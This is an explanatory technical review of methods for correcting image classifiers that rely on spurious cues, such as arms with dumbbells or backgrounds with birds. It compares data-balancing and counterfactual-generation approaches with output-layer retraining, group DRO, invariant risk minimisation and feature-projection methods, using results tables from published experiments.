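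The method can work even when a group is empty, because the generator makes the new images, the teacher labels them, and neither requires an example of the missing combination in the training set. An edited photograph of an armless dumbbell, labelled "dumbbell", can serve the same purpose as a real one. Bender and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with a perfect correlation, and the classifiers still improved.

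Those two tests were fairly easy for the generator. The misleading cue was the brightness of the background in one and the opacity of a tag in the corner of a portrait in the other, and a generator can vary either without changing the object. A generator trained only on images of held dumbbells would have to fill in the part of the handle behind the fingers, and it may itself have merged the dumbbell with the hand. One trained on a wider range of images would have a better chance of separating them.

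Delzer and Bender also found that the method failed on a version of the tissue dataset in which only one of the four groups was rare. Average group accuracy did not change, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. They used a single round and retrained only the last layer, so a network without separate features for the two cues could not have benefited.

Slow image generation has been another obstacle. Delzer and Bender made four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, or 4,000 in total. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) measured the same generator at about 0.02 images per second on the synthetic squares. At that rate, 4,000 images would take more than two days on one processor. Their replacement makes about 48 images per second. It encodes an image with a large pretrained model, moves the representation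 along one direction that stands for a single concept, and decodes the result, without running a search for each image. The slower generator still produced the larger improvement on the squares.

The new version also reduces the teacher's work. Each direction has a fixed meaning, so the teacher can judge it once from a sheet of before-and-after pictures instead of judging every image. In a test on ImageNet's freight cars and passenger cars, the method found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified as a misleading cue for freight cars. It also found a cue they had not reported, a central view down a receding railway track. One round of correction for the track raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

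### Objections to changing the data

The number of groups doubles with each added companion. Two classes and k companions, each present or absent, give 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups, which is 4 for the arm alone and 64 for five companions. As companions are added, the rarest groups soon have no photographs, which makes it impossible to balance all the groups. For example, if 2% of the 500 dumbbell photographs lack an arm and, independently, 2% lack a bench, the expected number that lack both is 0.2.

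Covering all 2ᵏ combinations of a class's k companions may also be unnecessary. If the companions' contributions to the score simply add up, breaking each link separately is enough, and that takes only k kinds of new image. Counterfactual distillation does this by changing one feature at a time. Most classes also seem to have few harmful companions. Neuhaus and colleagues found an average of 1.4 spurious directions per class in the ImageNet classes where they found any. The number of classes is a more serious problem for distillation. Delzer and Bender note that each altered image covers only one change of class, and with 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible changes.

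Subsampling discards most of the data, keeping only 224 of 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. It still works, partly because of which examples it removes. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups helps a classifier with the widest possible margin if extreme examples are fairly common. Extreme examples determine where the boundary lies, and a large group has more of them than a small one. Cutting the groups to equal size removes the larger group's advantage.

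This defence assumes that the smallest group is big enough to represent its kind. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the smallest group had eight training images, so a balanced set had only 32, and retraining the output layer on it usually helped little. Their validation sets had only two images from each of the smallest groups, so one mistake changed a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

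Generated images contain artefacts, which a network could learn as a new shortcut. If all the armless dumbbells in a training set are edited photographs, for example, the network could learn that traces of editing mean "dumbbell". The remedy is to edit every class in the same way. Yadav and colleagues do this by repainting all their training images, and counterfactual distillation partly does so by adding arms to other equipment as well as removing them from dumbbells. In the 2026 version, Bender and colleagues also automatically discard altered images that look too unlike real ones. Neither precaution guarantees good images, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated versions.

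New data can also bring new correlations. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four sources, treating each source as a hospital. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on those images plus a second hospital's, and tested every network on both hospitals. In 43% of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

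This happens because hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Fluid in the lungs (edema) appears in 26% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another. In the combined data, anything that identifies the hospital helps predict the disease, even though it doesn't help within either hospital. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where results got worse, accuracy rose on the groups where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell on the others, as we would expect if the network had learned the shortcut.

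Compton and colleagues then discarded images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. This often helped, but in some cases training on the balanced set worked worse than training on images from one hospital or on all the images from both. Their results are a good reason not to add data indiscriminately, but a weaker reason not to add images chosen to break a known link, as long as someone checks what else the new images have in common.

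Balancing one cue can also strengthen another. Suppose the gym's ten photographs of dumbbells without arms all come from a shop's catalogue and have white backgrounds, which no other photograph has. In the original set, 2% of the dumbbell photographs have a white background. After subsampling, half of them do, so a white background becomes a useful cue for "dumbbell". Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that balanced data often differ from the data we would see if only the unwanted link were missing. They also found that balancing can interfere with other remedies, such as regularisation. They recommend working out how the label, the cue and the rest of the image influence one another before balancing.

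Finally, fully balancing a dataset may remove knowledge that a network ought to have, as Schwartz and Stanovsky argued about language data in 2022. The same problem can arise with images, such as the smudged shape from the first section that could be a dumbbell or a rolling pin. With the figures given there, a classifier that uses the gripping hand as a clue gets 80% of these cases right. A classifier trained on data in which hands appear equally often with both objects has to guess, and gets 50% right.

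Idrissi and colleagues suspect a similar problem in one of their text datasets, where only a small share of the examples contained the misleading cue. Balancing did much worse there than Group DRO, and they suggest that removing such a mild correlation was not worth the loss of data. One way to limit the damage is to balance only the companions that can trigger a class by themselves, as the feeder does when no hummingbird is present. Another is to balance the data only partially. Arms could remain more common with dumbbells than with other equipment, provided that the training set has enough dumbbells without arms for the network to learn what they look like.

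## Correcting the model and its training objective

The strongest argument for changing the model is that the existing photographs often contain enough information. In the gym example, a procedure that made better use of the 20 exceptions could learn to recognise the dumbbell without new photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the same 4,795 Waterbirds images but raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% by changing the objective and stopping training early.

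However, their procedure also used a label for each image's background, which standard training does not use. Nearly every model change needs information beyond the original photographs and class labels, such as a small balanced set of images or another network trained on different data. A method's practicality depends largely on how hard that information is to get.

### Retraining only the output layer

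Kirichenko and colleagues freeze a trained network's features and refit only the output layer on a balanced set of images. This can correct a network in condition (b). The balanced set is usually small compared with the number of activations, so many output layers would fit it. They therefore penalise large weights in a way that drives many of them to zero, and average the weights fitted to ten random balanced subsets. Refitting worked better on images the network hadn't trained on, perhaps because the network had memorised the exceptions among its training images.

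On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Fitting the new layer takes minutes, even on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

Since the earlier layers stayed fixed, the representation must already have held separate information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a class's score on Waterbirds was close to the sum of one score for the bird alone and one for the background alone. The toy dumbbell network works the same way.

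In a harsher test, they used joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half that always matched the class in training. When the two halves disagreed, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. But a new output layer could identify the class from the bottom half with high accuracy if that half showed something fairly simple, such as a second digit or a piece of clothing.

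Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to test what more elaborate training methods improve. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and Sagawa and colleagues' method reached 90.6%. After the team refitted both output layers on balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all their datasets, the specialised methods were then at most one or two percentage points better, so they had mostly improved the output weights rather than the features. Architecture and pretraining mattered much more, and a stronger pretrained network reached 97% on Waterbirds.

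Pretraining is therefore an important source of outside information. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from random initial weights. Standard training gave 67.4% accuracy on images where the bird and background clash, and retraining the output layer raised this only to 73.3%. The networks and measures differ from those of Kirichenko and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success on Waterbirds depends on features learned from ImageNet.

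### What new output weights leave behind

Le and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones did, so one of the four groups, malignant lesions with a patch, was empty. The team pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to create this group in the validation and test sets. The table gives the accuracy on each group, in per cent.

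| Group | Standard training | After retraining the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on malignant lesions rose sharply, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points. The retrained classifier was also more accurate on both classes with a patch than without one. If it had learned to ignore patches, they should have made little difference. It may instead have learned to tell real patches, which mark benign lesions, from pasted ones, which mark malignant lesions.

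Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. Retraining had set 96% of the output weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded mainly to patches. But some neurons with large remaining weights responded to both lesions and patches. These neurons responded to a lesion when no patch was in view, but switched to the patch when both were present. This suggests that patches still affected the model's output but does not prove it, because the output layer could use a second neuron to subtract the patch's contribution. The team also acknowledges that the heat maps behind this analysis may be inaccurate.

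Chew and Wang trace much of the problem to global average pooling, a step in most convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature, which shows where in the image the feature occurs. Global average pooling then averages each grid into a single number, which discards the locations.

Suppose one feature responds to any long, straight shape. On a grid of 49 positions, a dumbbell and a forearm each give an activation of 2, at five different positions. When either object appears alone, the feature's average activation is 10/49, or about 0.2, so the output layer can't distinguish them using this feature. The full grid could be used to distinguish them, because other features at the same positions, such as skin texture, show which object is there.

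Chew and Wang replace the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes each position's weight from all the features at that position. They train only this module and the output layer on a balanced set.

To measure the effect, they used joined pictures with a misleading digit in one half and the object to classify in the other. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. The table shows how much of the total change came from replacing the object.

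| Network | Share of change due to the object |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Output layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Output layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Output layer retrained with attention | 95.2% |
| Standard training on data where digits predict nothing | 95.6% |

Retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts more weights than adding attention does, so greater flexibility alone doesn't explain the improvement. The gains in accuracy were smaller. On six datasets, attention added 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points to the accuracy of output-layer retraining on images that break the correlation. It gave no advantage on coloured digits, where the misleading cue covers the same pixels as the object. A dumbbell and an arm should be easier to separate, since they overlap only at the hand.

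Refitting the output layer also cannot fully change some tendencies, because they arise in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues studied a network trained on ImageNet that classified images by shape in only 21.4% of cases where shape and texture disagreed. Refitting its output layer on images with misleading textures raised the figure to 34.0%. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

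### Where the balance comes from

Output-layer retraining doesn't avoid the need for balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it sometimes seemed to work without a balanced set. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, which was that standard training pulls each class's representations towards an average dominated by the large groups, and that unseen images escape this effect.

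They then varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining helped substantially only when the retraining images were better balanced than the original training set, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was usually close to what standard training of the whole network achieved with the same balance. On Waterbirds, the correlation between these two accuracies was above 0.9.

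This also explains some methods that use no group labels for training. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each retraining image a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, and γ controls how strongly to favour the images it got wrong. (A further factor adjusts for class size.) If the gym network relies on the arm, p is about 0.98 for an ordinary photograph and 0.02 for an exception. With γ = 4, each exception counts about 47 times as much as an ordinary photograph, close to the 49 that exact balancing requires. The method has therefore balanced the groups without knowing what they are.

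Retraining only the output layer requires balancing just a small set of images, not the whole training set. Someone might have to check a few hundred gym photographs for arms instead of many thousands. But if the small set comes from the same source as the training set and contains no armless dumbbells, retraining on it can't correct the network.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective for the whole network. Instead of minimising the average loss, Sagawa and colleagues look for the network weights θ that minimise

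max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. A gym network that relies only on the arm has an error rate of 2% overall but 100% on the worst group, so the new objective counts it as a failure. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted sum. It requires a group label for every training image.

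The objective can still fail if the network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero on all groups and satisfies both the average and worst-group objectives. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, either a penalty on large weights or early stopping. The penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images, in per cent.

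| Dataset and regularisation | Standard objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation alone made the results of training with the standard objective worse. A network that can no longer fit every image has to make some errors, and the average loss is lowest when those errors fall on small groups. Group DRO shifts them to groups with lower loss.

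Even with the weight penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 percentage points worse on new images than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. So Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by experiment. In the gym, this adds 0.32C for a group of 10 and 0.045C for a group of 490, so training pushes the loss on the exceptions lower.

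A small group may also be unrepresentative. If all ten armless dumbbells lie on exercise mats, a network could do well on that group and still miss dumbbells on a rack. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report that existing robust methods consistently failed when the small groups in the test data differed from those in training. Their extension protects against both the worst group and shifts within each group. It accounts for how much the loss could rise if each image's representation moved by up to ε/√n, where n is the number of training images in the group, so smaller groups get a wider margin. This might cover a change from mats to racks if the network already represents such differences, but it can't supply examples of a group that is missing altogether.

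### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation uses information about where photographs came from instead of group labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows photographed in two countries, with green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, whereas a cow's shape should predict the label equally well in both. The method therefore looks for a representation for which the same output layer is optimal in every environment (here, each country).

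Suppose a second gym contributes as many photographs as the first, but the arm predicts the label correctly in only 80% of them instead of 98%. Across the pooled photographs, the arm's prediction is correct 89% of the time. A network that used only the arm would do best with a score of 3.89 in the first gym and 1.39 in the second, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 80%. Standard training on the pooled data would settle on 2.09, which corresponds to 89% and is too low for the first gym and too high for the second.

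The practical version of the method detects this mismatch by imagining that all of the network's scores are multiplied by a number w. It minimises

Σ over environments e of [L_e + λ(slope of L_e with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

where L_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the arm-only network, the slope is −0.19 in the first gym, where larger scores would reduce the loss, and +0.19 in the second, where smaller ones would. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so standard training finds nothing to improve. Their squares don't cancel, so the new objective penalises the network. A feature that was right 95% of the time in both gyms could have a slope of zero in both and incur no penalty.

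Minimising the loss in the worse of the two gyms would not have the same effect, because the arm is useful in both. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the worst loss across environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the losses. Group DRO avoids this problem because its groups include photographs in which relying on the arm gives the wrong answer.

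The method needs a label for the source of each photograph, which may be easier to get than a label for every arm. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy this information by shuffling their data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) emphasises that the method works only if the strength of the misleading link varies between environments. If every dumbbell in every gym appears with an arm and nothing else does, the method can't separate dumbbells from arms.

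The number of environments is a more serious limitation. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simplified model in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others vary between environments. When the image is a linear function of these features, the method finds the right classifier if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, it relies partly on the varying features. If 20 features varied between gyms, the method would need data from at least 21 gyms.

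Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in the nonlinear case, a classifier can nearly satisfy the invariant risk minimization objective and behave almost perfectly in the training environments, but act like a classifier trained the standard way in environments that are different enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the objective can miss even simple invariances and generalise worse than standard training.

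Experiments with invariant risk minimisation have given mixed results. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares it with standard training on coloured digits. With the smaller of two training sets, worst-group accuracy was 62% for invariant risk minimisation and 60% for standard training. With the larger one, it was 84% and 76%. In synthetic data, invariant risk minimisation benefited more than standard training from greater differences between environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2021 study of language data that found little improvement over standard training. Coloured digits are a favourable case because researchers can set how strongly colour predicts the label in each environment.

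### Removing the companion's direction

If a direction in the network's activations represents the companion object, researchers can try to remove it without training the network again. To estimate the direction, they can subtract the average representation of photographs without an arm from the average of photographs with one, and scale the result to a length of 1. For an image with representation h and an estimated arm direction v, the network then uses

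h′ = h − (h · v)v

This operation, called projection, removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) works roughly this way. The extra information is images labelled by whether they show the arm.

Projecting out the arm direction leaves the dumbbell feature intact if the two directions are perpendicular. If the angle between them is 30° and a dumbbell adds a vector of length 1 to the representation, that vector has a component of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 along the arm direction and a component of sin 30° = 0.5 perpendicular to it. Projection removes the first component, leaving half the dumbbell's signal. An output layer that requires a signal of at least 0.6 would then fail to detect any dumbbells.

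A new output layer could double the weight on what remains after projection, but this would also double the noise in that part of the representation. If the network has merged the two objects completely, the angle between their directions is zero and projection deletes both. The method therefore works best on a network that already separates the objects well.

The estimate of v can cause damage even when the arm and dumbbell directions are at right angles. In the gym, 98% of the photographs with an arm contain a dumbbell, compared with 2% of those without. Subtracting the average of the photographs without an arm from the average of those with one gives a vector with 1 part arm and 0.96 parts dumbbell. Removing this direction leaves only one dimension, on which an arm has a value of 0.69 and a dumbbell a value of −0.72. An arm lifting a dumbbell therefore has a value of −0.03 and is almost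 indistinguishable from an empty floor. To avoid this, researchers can compare photographs with and without arms separately within each class and average the two differences. This requires photographs of dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells, or edited pairs of images in which only the arm changes.

Another option is to penalise the network for responding to the arm and then continue training. If s is the class score, the new objective is

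average loss + μ(∇ₕs · v)²

where ∇ₕs shows how the score changes with each activation, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The toy network has weights of 2 for the dumbbell and 3 for the arm, so its sensitivity to the arm is 3 and its penalty is 9μ. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by removing the arm's weight, and then raise the dumbbell's weight to compensate.

Unlike projection, the penalty lets the network adjust to the loss of the arm. If training also changes the earlier layers, the network can move the arm and dumbbell directions further apart, although the original estimate of v may then no longer match the arm. The penalty needs the same labelled images as projection, and if the estimate of v is contaminated, it would penalise the dumbbell too. It also limits only the response to small changes along v, so the network could still react to a large one, such as a whole arm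 appearing. Singh and colleagues reserve part of the representation for recognising objects without their usual context. The next section compares their method with data changes.

### Separating objects before classifying them

Some methods divide the image into objects before the classifier uses it. In a slot-based model, the network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small number of slots then compete for each position, and each slot summarises the positions assigned to it. Ideally, one slot represents the dumbbell and another represents the arm. These models usually learn without object outlines, often by reconstructing the image or its features from the slots.

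Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, used this kind of model to find concepts that recur across images, then balanced how often the classifier saw them during training. This makes their approach partly a data change. It doesn't require group labels, but it depends on the slots separating the right things. If a hand and a dumbbell always appear together, training a model by reconstruction does little to separate them into different slots.

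*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose segmentation models have largely solved object separation. Its method uses such a model to outline each object, then cuts the objects out and gives them to an existing classifier one at a time. On images with misleading backgrounds, this worked much better than slot-based models. The outside information comes from the segmentation model, which learned to outline objects by training on a large collection of other images.

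Results from Kirichenko and colleagues suggest how much a perfect outline could help. They took a classifier that had received no correction for backgrounds and tested it on nine broad ImageNet classes. It was right about 86% of the time when the objects were on randomly chosen backgrounds, and 92% of the time when they were on plain black.

Companion objects are harder to deal with than backgrounds, because a segmentation model outlines the companion too, and the system then has to choose which cut-out to use. In the toy network, the arm alone scores 3 for "dumbbell" and the dumbbell alone scores 2. A system that picked the highest-scoring cut-out would choose the arm, and would also report a dumbbell when the hand was empty. Segmentation can separate the objects, but it doesn't correct a classifier that has learned to call an arm a dumbbell. Correcting the classifier would also require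 training it on the cut-outs, with the arms labelled as arms or as background.

### Using other networks to find the exceptions

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces CHORD, a method that uses disagreements between representations to find exceptions that nobody has labelled. Li, Liu and colleagues observed that a misleading cue may be hard to isolate in one network's representation but obvious in another's. CHORD first computes the average representation of each class, then flags any image that lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own class. In the gym, a dumbbell on the floor might lie closer to the average of "other equipment".

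CHORD repeats this with other pretrained networks, six of them in the main image experiments, including CLIP. All the networks process the same images, so each can contribute a list of flagged images without matching features across networks. Other networks may flag images for irrelevant reasons, so CHORD tests each list in the original network by rescaling that network's activations to shrink the difference between flagged and unflagged images. CHORD keeps a flagged image as a likely exception if this moves it closest to its own class and the original network had also flagged it.

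Finally, the method fits a new output layer on batches with equal numbers of likely exceptions and ordinary images. Images with more support from the different networks appear more often. After training, only the original network, its rescaled activations and the new output layer are used.

On CelebA, Li and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 89.1%. When they used only the original network's own representation to flag images, accuracy on that measure reached 84.3%. When they replaced the six outside networks' lists with random ones of the same size, it fell to 75.3%, so the lists contained useful information. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4%, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%.

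Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 72.6% to 93.1%, but this is weaker evidence that CHORD works without balanced data. CHORD searches for exceptions in the validation set, which in Waterbirds already shows each type of bird equally often on land and water. CelebA is a better test because its validation set has much the same imbalance as its training set.

CHORD replaces group labels with outside networks trained on far more images than the original training set contains. Such networks may be harder to find in specialised fields. Like other forms of output-layer retraining, CHORD also requires the original network to have a usable feature for the true object.

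## Experiments that compare data changes with model changes

A fair comparison of the two kinds of correction would need to give each the same starting network, photographs and outside information. Published experiments meet only some of these conditions, and the best-performing method differs between them. Many use misleading cues other than companion objects, such as the brightness of the background or a patient's sex, so they provide only indirect evidence about merging.

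### Skis without skiers

Singh and colleagues used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for 171 kinds of object and background material. They reported that its training set had 2,209 photographs of skis with a person and 29 without one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the work and found that 2,209 was the total, so 2,180 of the photographs include a person. Either way, about 1.3% of the ski photographs have no person, so the correlation is slightly stronger than in the gym example.

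To find the objects with the worst problem, Singh and colleagues trained a standard network and calculated a ratio for each object b and possible companion z:

bias(b, z) = average probability of b in images of b with z ÷ average probability of b in images of b without z

The ratio was 2.3 for skis, 7.4 for skateboards and 339 for baseball gloves when the companion was a person. The team selected the 20 objects with the highest ratios, considering only companions that appear in at least 20% of an object's photographs.

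They then made two test sets for each object, one with photographs of the object without its companion and one with photographs of the two together. Both sets also include every test photograph without the object. For skis, there are 9 photographs of skis without a person, 984 of skis with a person, and 39,511 without skis.

The score is average precision. The network ranks all the photographs in a test set by how likely they are to show skis. For each photograph that does show skis, precision is the share of photographs ranked at or above it that show skis, and average precision is the mean of these shares. It can be low even when all the ski photographs rank near the top. If the nine photographs of skis alone came 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th out of 39,520, the average precision would be only 10%. Scores also tend to be lower for rarer objects, so some of the gap between the two test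 sets would remain even if the presence of people didn't affect the network's rankings. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same test set.

Singh and colleagues tried two simple data changes. One removed every training photograph in which any of the 20 objects appeared with its companion. The other multiplied an object's loss by ten in photographs where it appeared without its companion.

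They also proposed two methods. The first uses attention maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a class score. For photographs with both skis and a person, the team multiplied the maps for the two classes position by position, summed the products and added the result to the loss, so that training would reduce the overlap between the maps. Training could also lower this sum by moving the maps away from both objects, so another term penalised differences from the original network's maps.

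Their other method splits the 2,048 activations before the output layer into two halves. Training uses both halves for photographs of skis with a person. For photographs of skis alone, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and does not update that half's output weights, so the network can learn to recognise the skis only through the first half. It also gives these photographs extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of photographs with the companion to photographs without it (about 8.7 for skis), with a minimum of 3. Fixed weights like these are a data change, so the method combines a data change with a model change.

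The table gives the mean over the 20 objects, in per cent.

| Method | Object alone (2020) | With companion (2020) | Object alone (replication) | With companion (replication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Removing joint images | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
| Weighting exceptions | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Attention-map loss | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
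| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

In both experiments, a data change scored highest on objects alone, though it was a different change each time, and it lowered the score on objects with their companions by about five points. Splitting the features gained almost as much on objects alone and barely lowered the other score. The results differ most on the effect of removing images that show objects with their companions. Singh and colleagues found that this ruined performance on such images, whereas Kim and colleagues found a loss of 5.4 points, even though they had removed 29,332 of the 82,783 training images. Kim and colleagues wrote their own code because the original wasn't available, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

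The replication also tested the two parts of the split-feature method separately. Splitting the features without the extra weights gave 23.6% on objects alone, slightly below standard training. Using the weights without the split gave 24.0%, and using both gave 28.1%. The split therefore helped only when the exceptions were also given more weight. The weights may have done little by themselves because they were small. They were at the minimum of 3 for 13 of the 20 objects, and weights of 10 gave 28.5% without the split.

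The averages also hide large differences between objects. In the original results, about three-quarters of the gain from splitting the features came from skis, skateboards and baseball gloves. Precision on photographs of skis alone rose from 2.8% to 27.0%, but 7 of the 20 objects did worse. Precision on cups without dining tables, for example, fell from 33.0% to 27.4%. The test set had only nine photographs of skis alone, so ranking one or two of them differently could change the skis score considerably.

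Singh and colleagues also tested their COCO-Stuff networks on UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in odd situations, such as a cat on a skateboard. Only three of the 20 objects appear in UnRel. Standard training scored 42.0%, the attention-map loss 45.3% and split features 52.1%. They did not report results for the data changes on this test, but Kim and colleagues did in their replication. Their table lists 43.0% for standard training, 44.4% for weighting exceptions, 46.8% for the attention-map loss, 48.6% for removing joint images and 49.9% for split features, although they describe removing joint images as the best method in the text. Weighting exceptions had done well on COCO-Stuff but helped much less with scenes from another source.

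In the replication, weighting exceptions worked much better than the other methods for clothing attributes, such as "trapeze" and "striped", when they appeared without their usual companions. The rate at which a correct attribute was among the network's top three guesses rose from 7.0% to 29.5% with weighting and to 12.2% with split features. But weighting was slightly worse than the other methods over all 250 attributes. For animal attributes, split features did no better than standard training, and removing joint images did best on attributes without their companions. The ranking of the methods therefore differed between datasets, even though the methods and code were the same.

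### Five corrections with eight exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender ran a comparison under much harsher conditions in April 2026. They made two versions of each of four datasets, and each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, the misleading cue agrees with the class in 98% of images, which leaves two rare groups, as in the gym. In the other, the cue is evenly split in one class but has the same value in 98% of the other class, which leaves one rare group. Every rare group in these eight datasets has eight training images and two validation images. A ninth dataset has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. A follicle's size naturally correlates with its stage of growth, so the rare groups in this dataset are larger.

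The misleading cue was background brightness in pictures of squares, watermark opacity in a task about smiling, a person's sex in a task about blond hair, and staining colour in tissue images from two hospitals. The team trained one ResNet-18 per dataset from random weights and applied every correction to the same network. On the squares with two rare groups, the uncorrected network classified every training image correctly but only 1.8% of the worst group in the test set, so it had memorised the exceptions in the training set.

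The five corrections were retraining the output layer on balanced data, group DRO, projecting out the direction of the cue, penalising the network's response to that direction, and counterfactual distillation. All except counterfactual distillation used correct group labels. The table shows average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Output layer | Group DRO | Projection | Response penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
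|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, two rare groups | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
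| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Counterfactual distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two more. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on only four datasets and beat the response penalty by an average of 2.9 points. It failed on the tissue images with one rare group, where retraining the output layer had the highest average group accuracy and group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because it takes a specialist to judge whether an altered tissue image is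 realistic.

Several choices in the set-up favoured counterfactual distillation, so its success is weaker evidence for changing the data than it appears. Most importantly, its teacher network was trained on data with equally sized groups, which gave the method information from unbiased data that no other method received.

Retraining the output layer, on the other hand, relied on balanced sets that mostly had only 32 images. The team took these images from the training data so that no method would have extra photographs, although retraining works better on images that the network hasn't trained on. In most cases the network had already memorised all 32, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the weights. For follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, and the uncorrected network classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Retraining the output layer then came within 1.2 points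 of counterfactual distillation on average group accuracy and beat it on the worst group.

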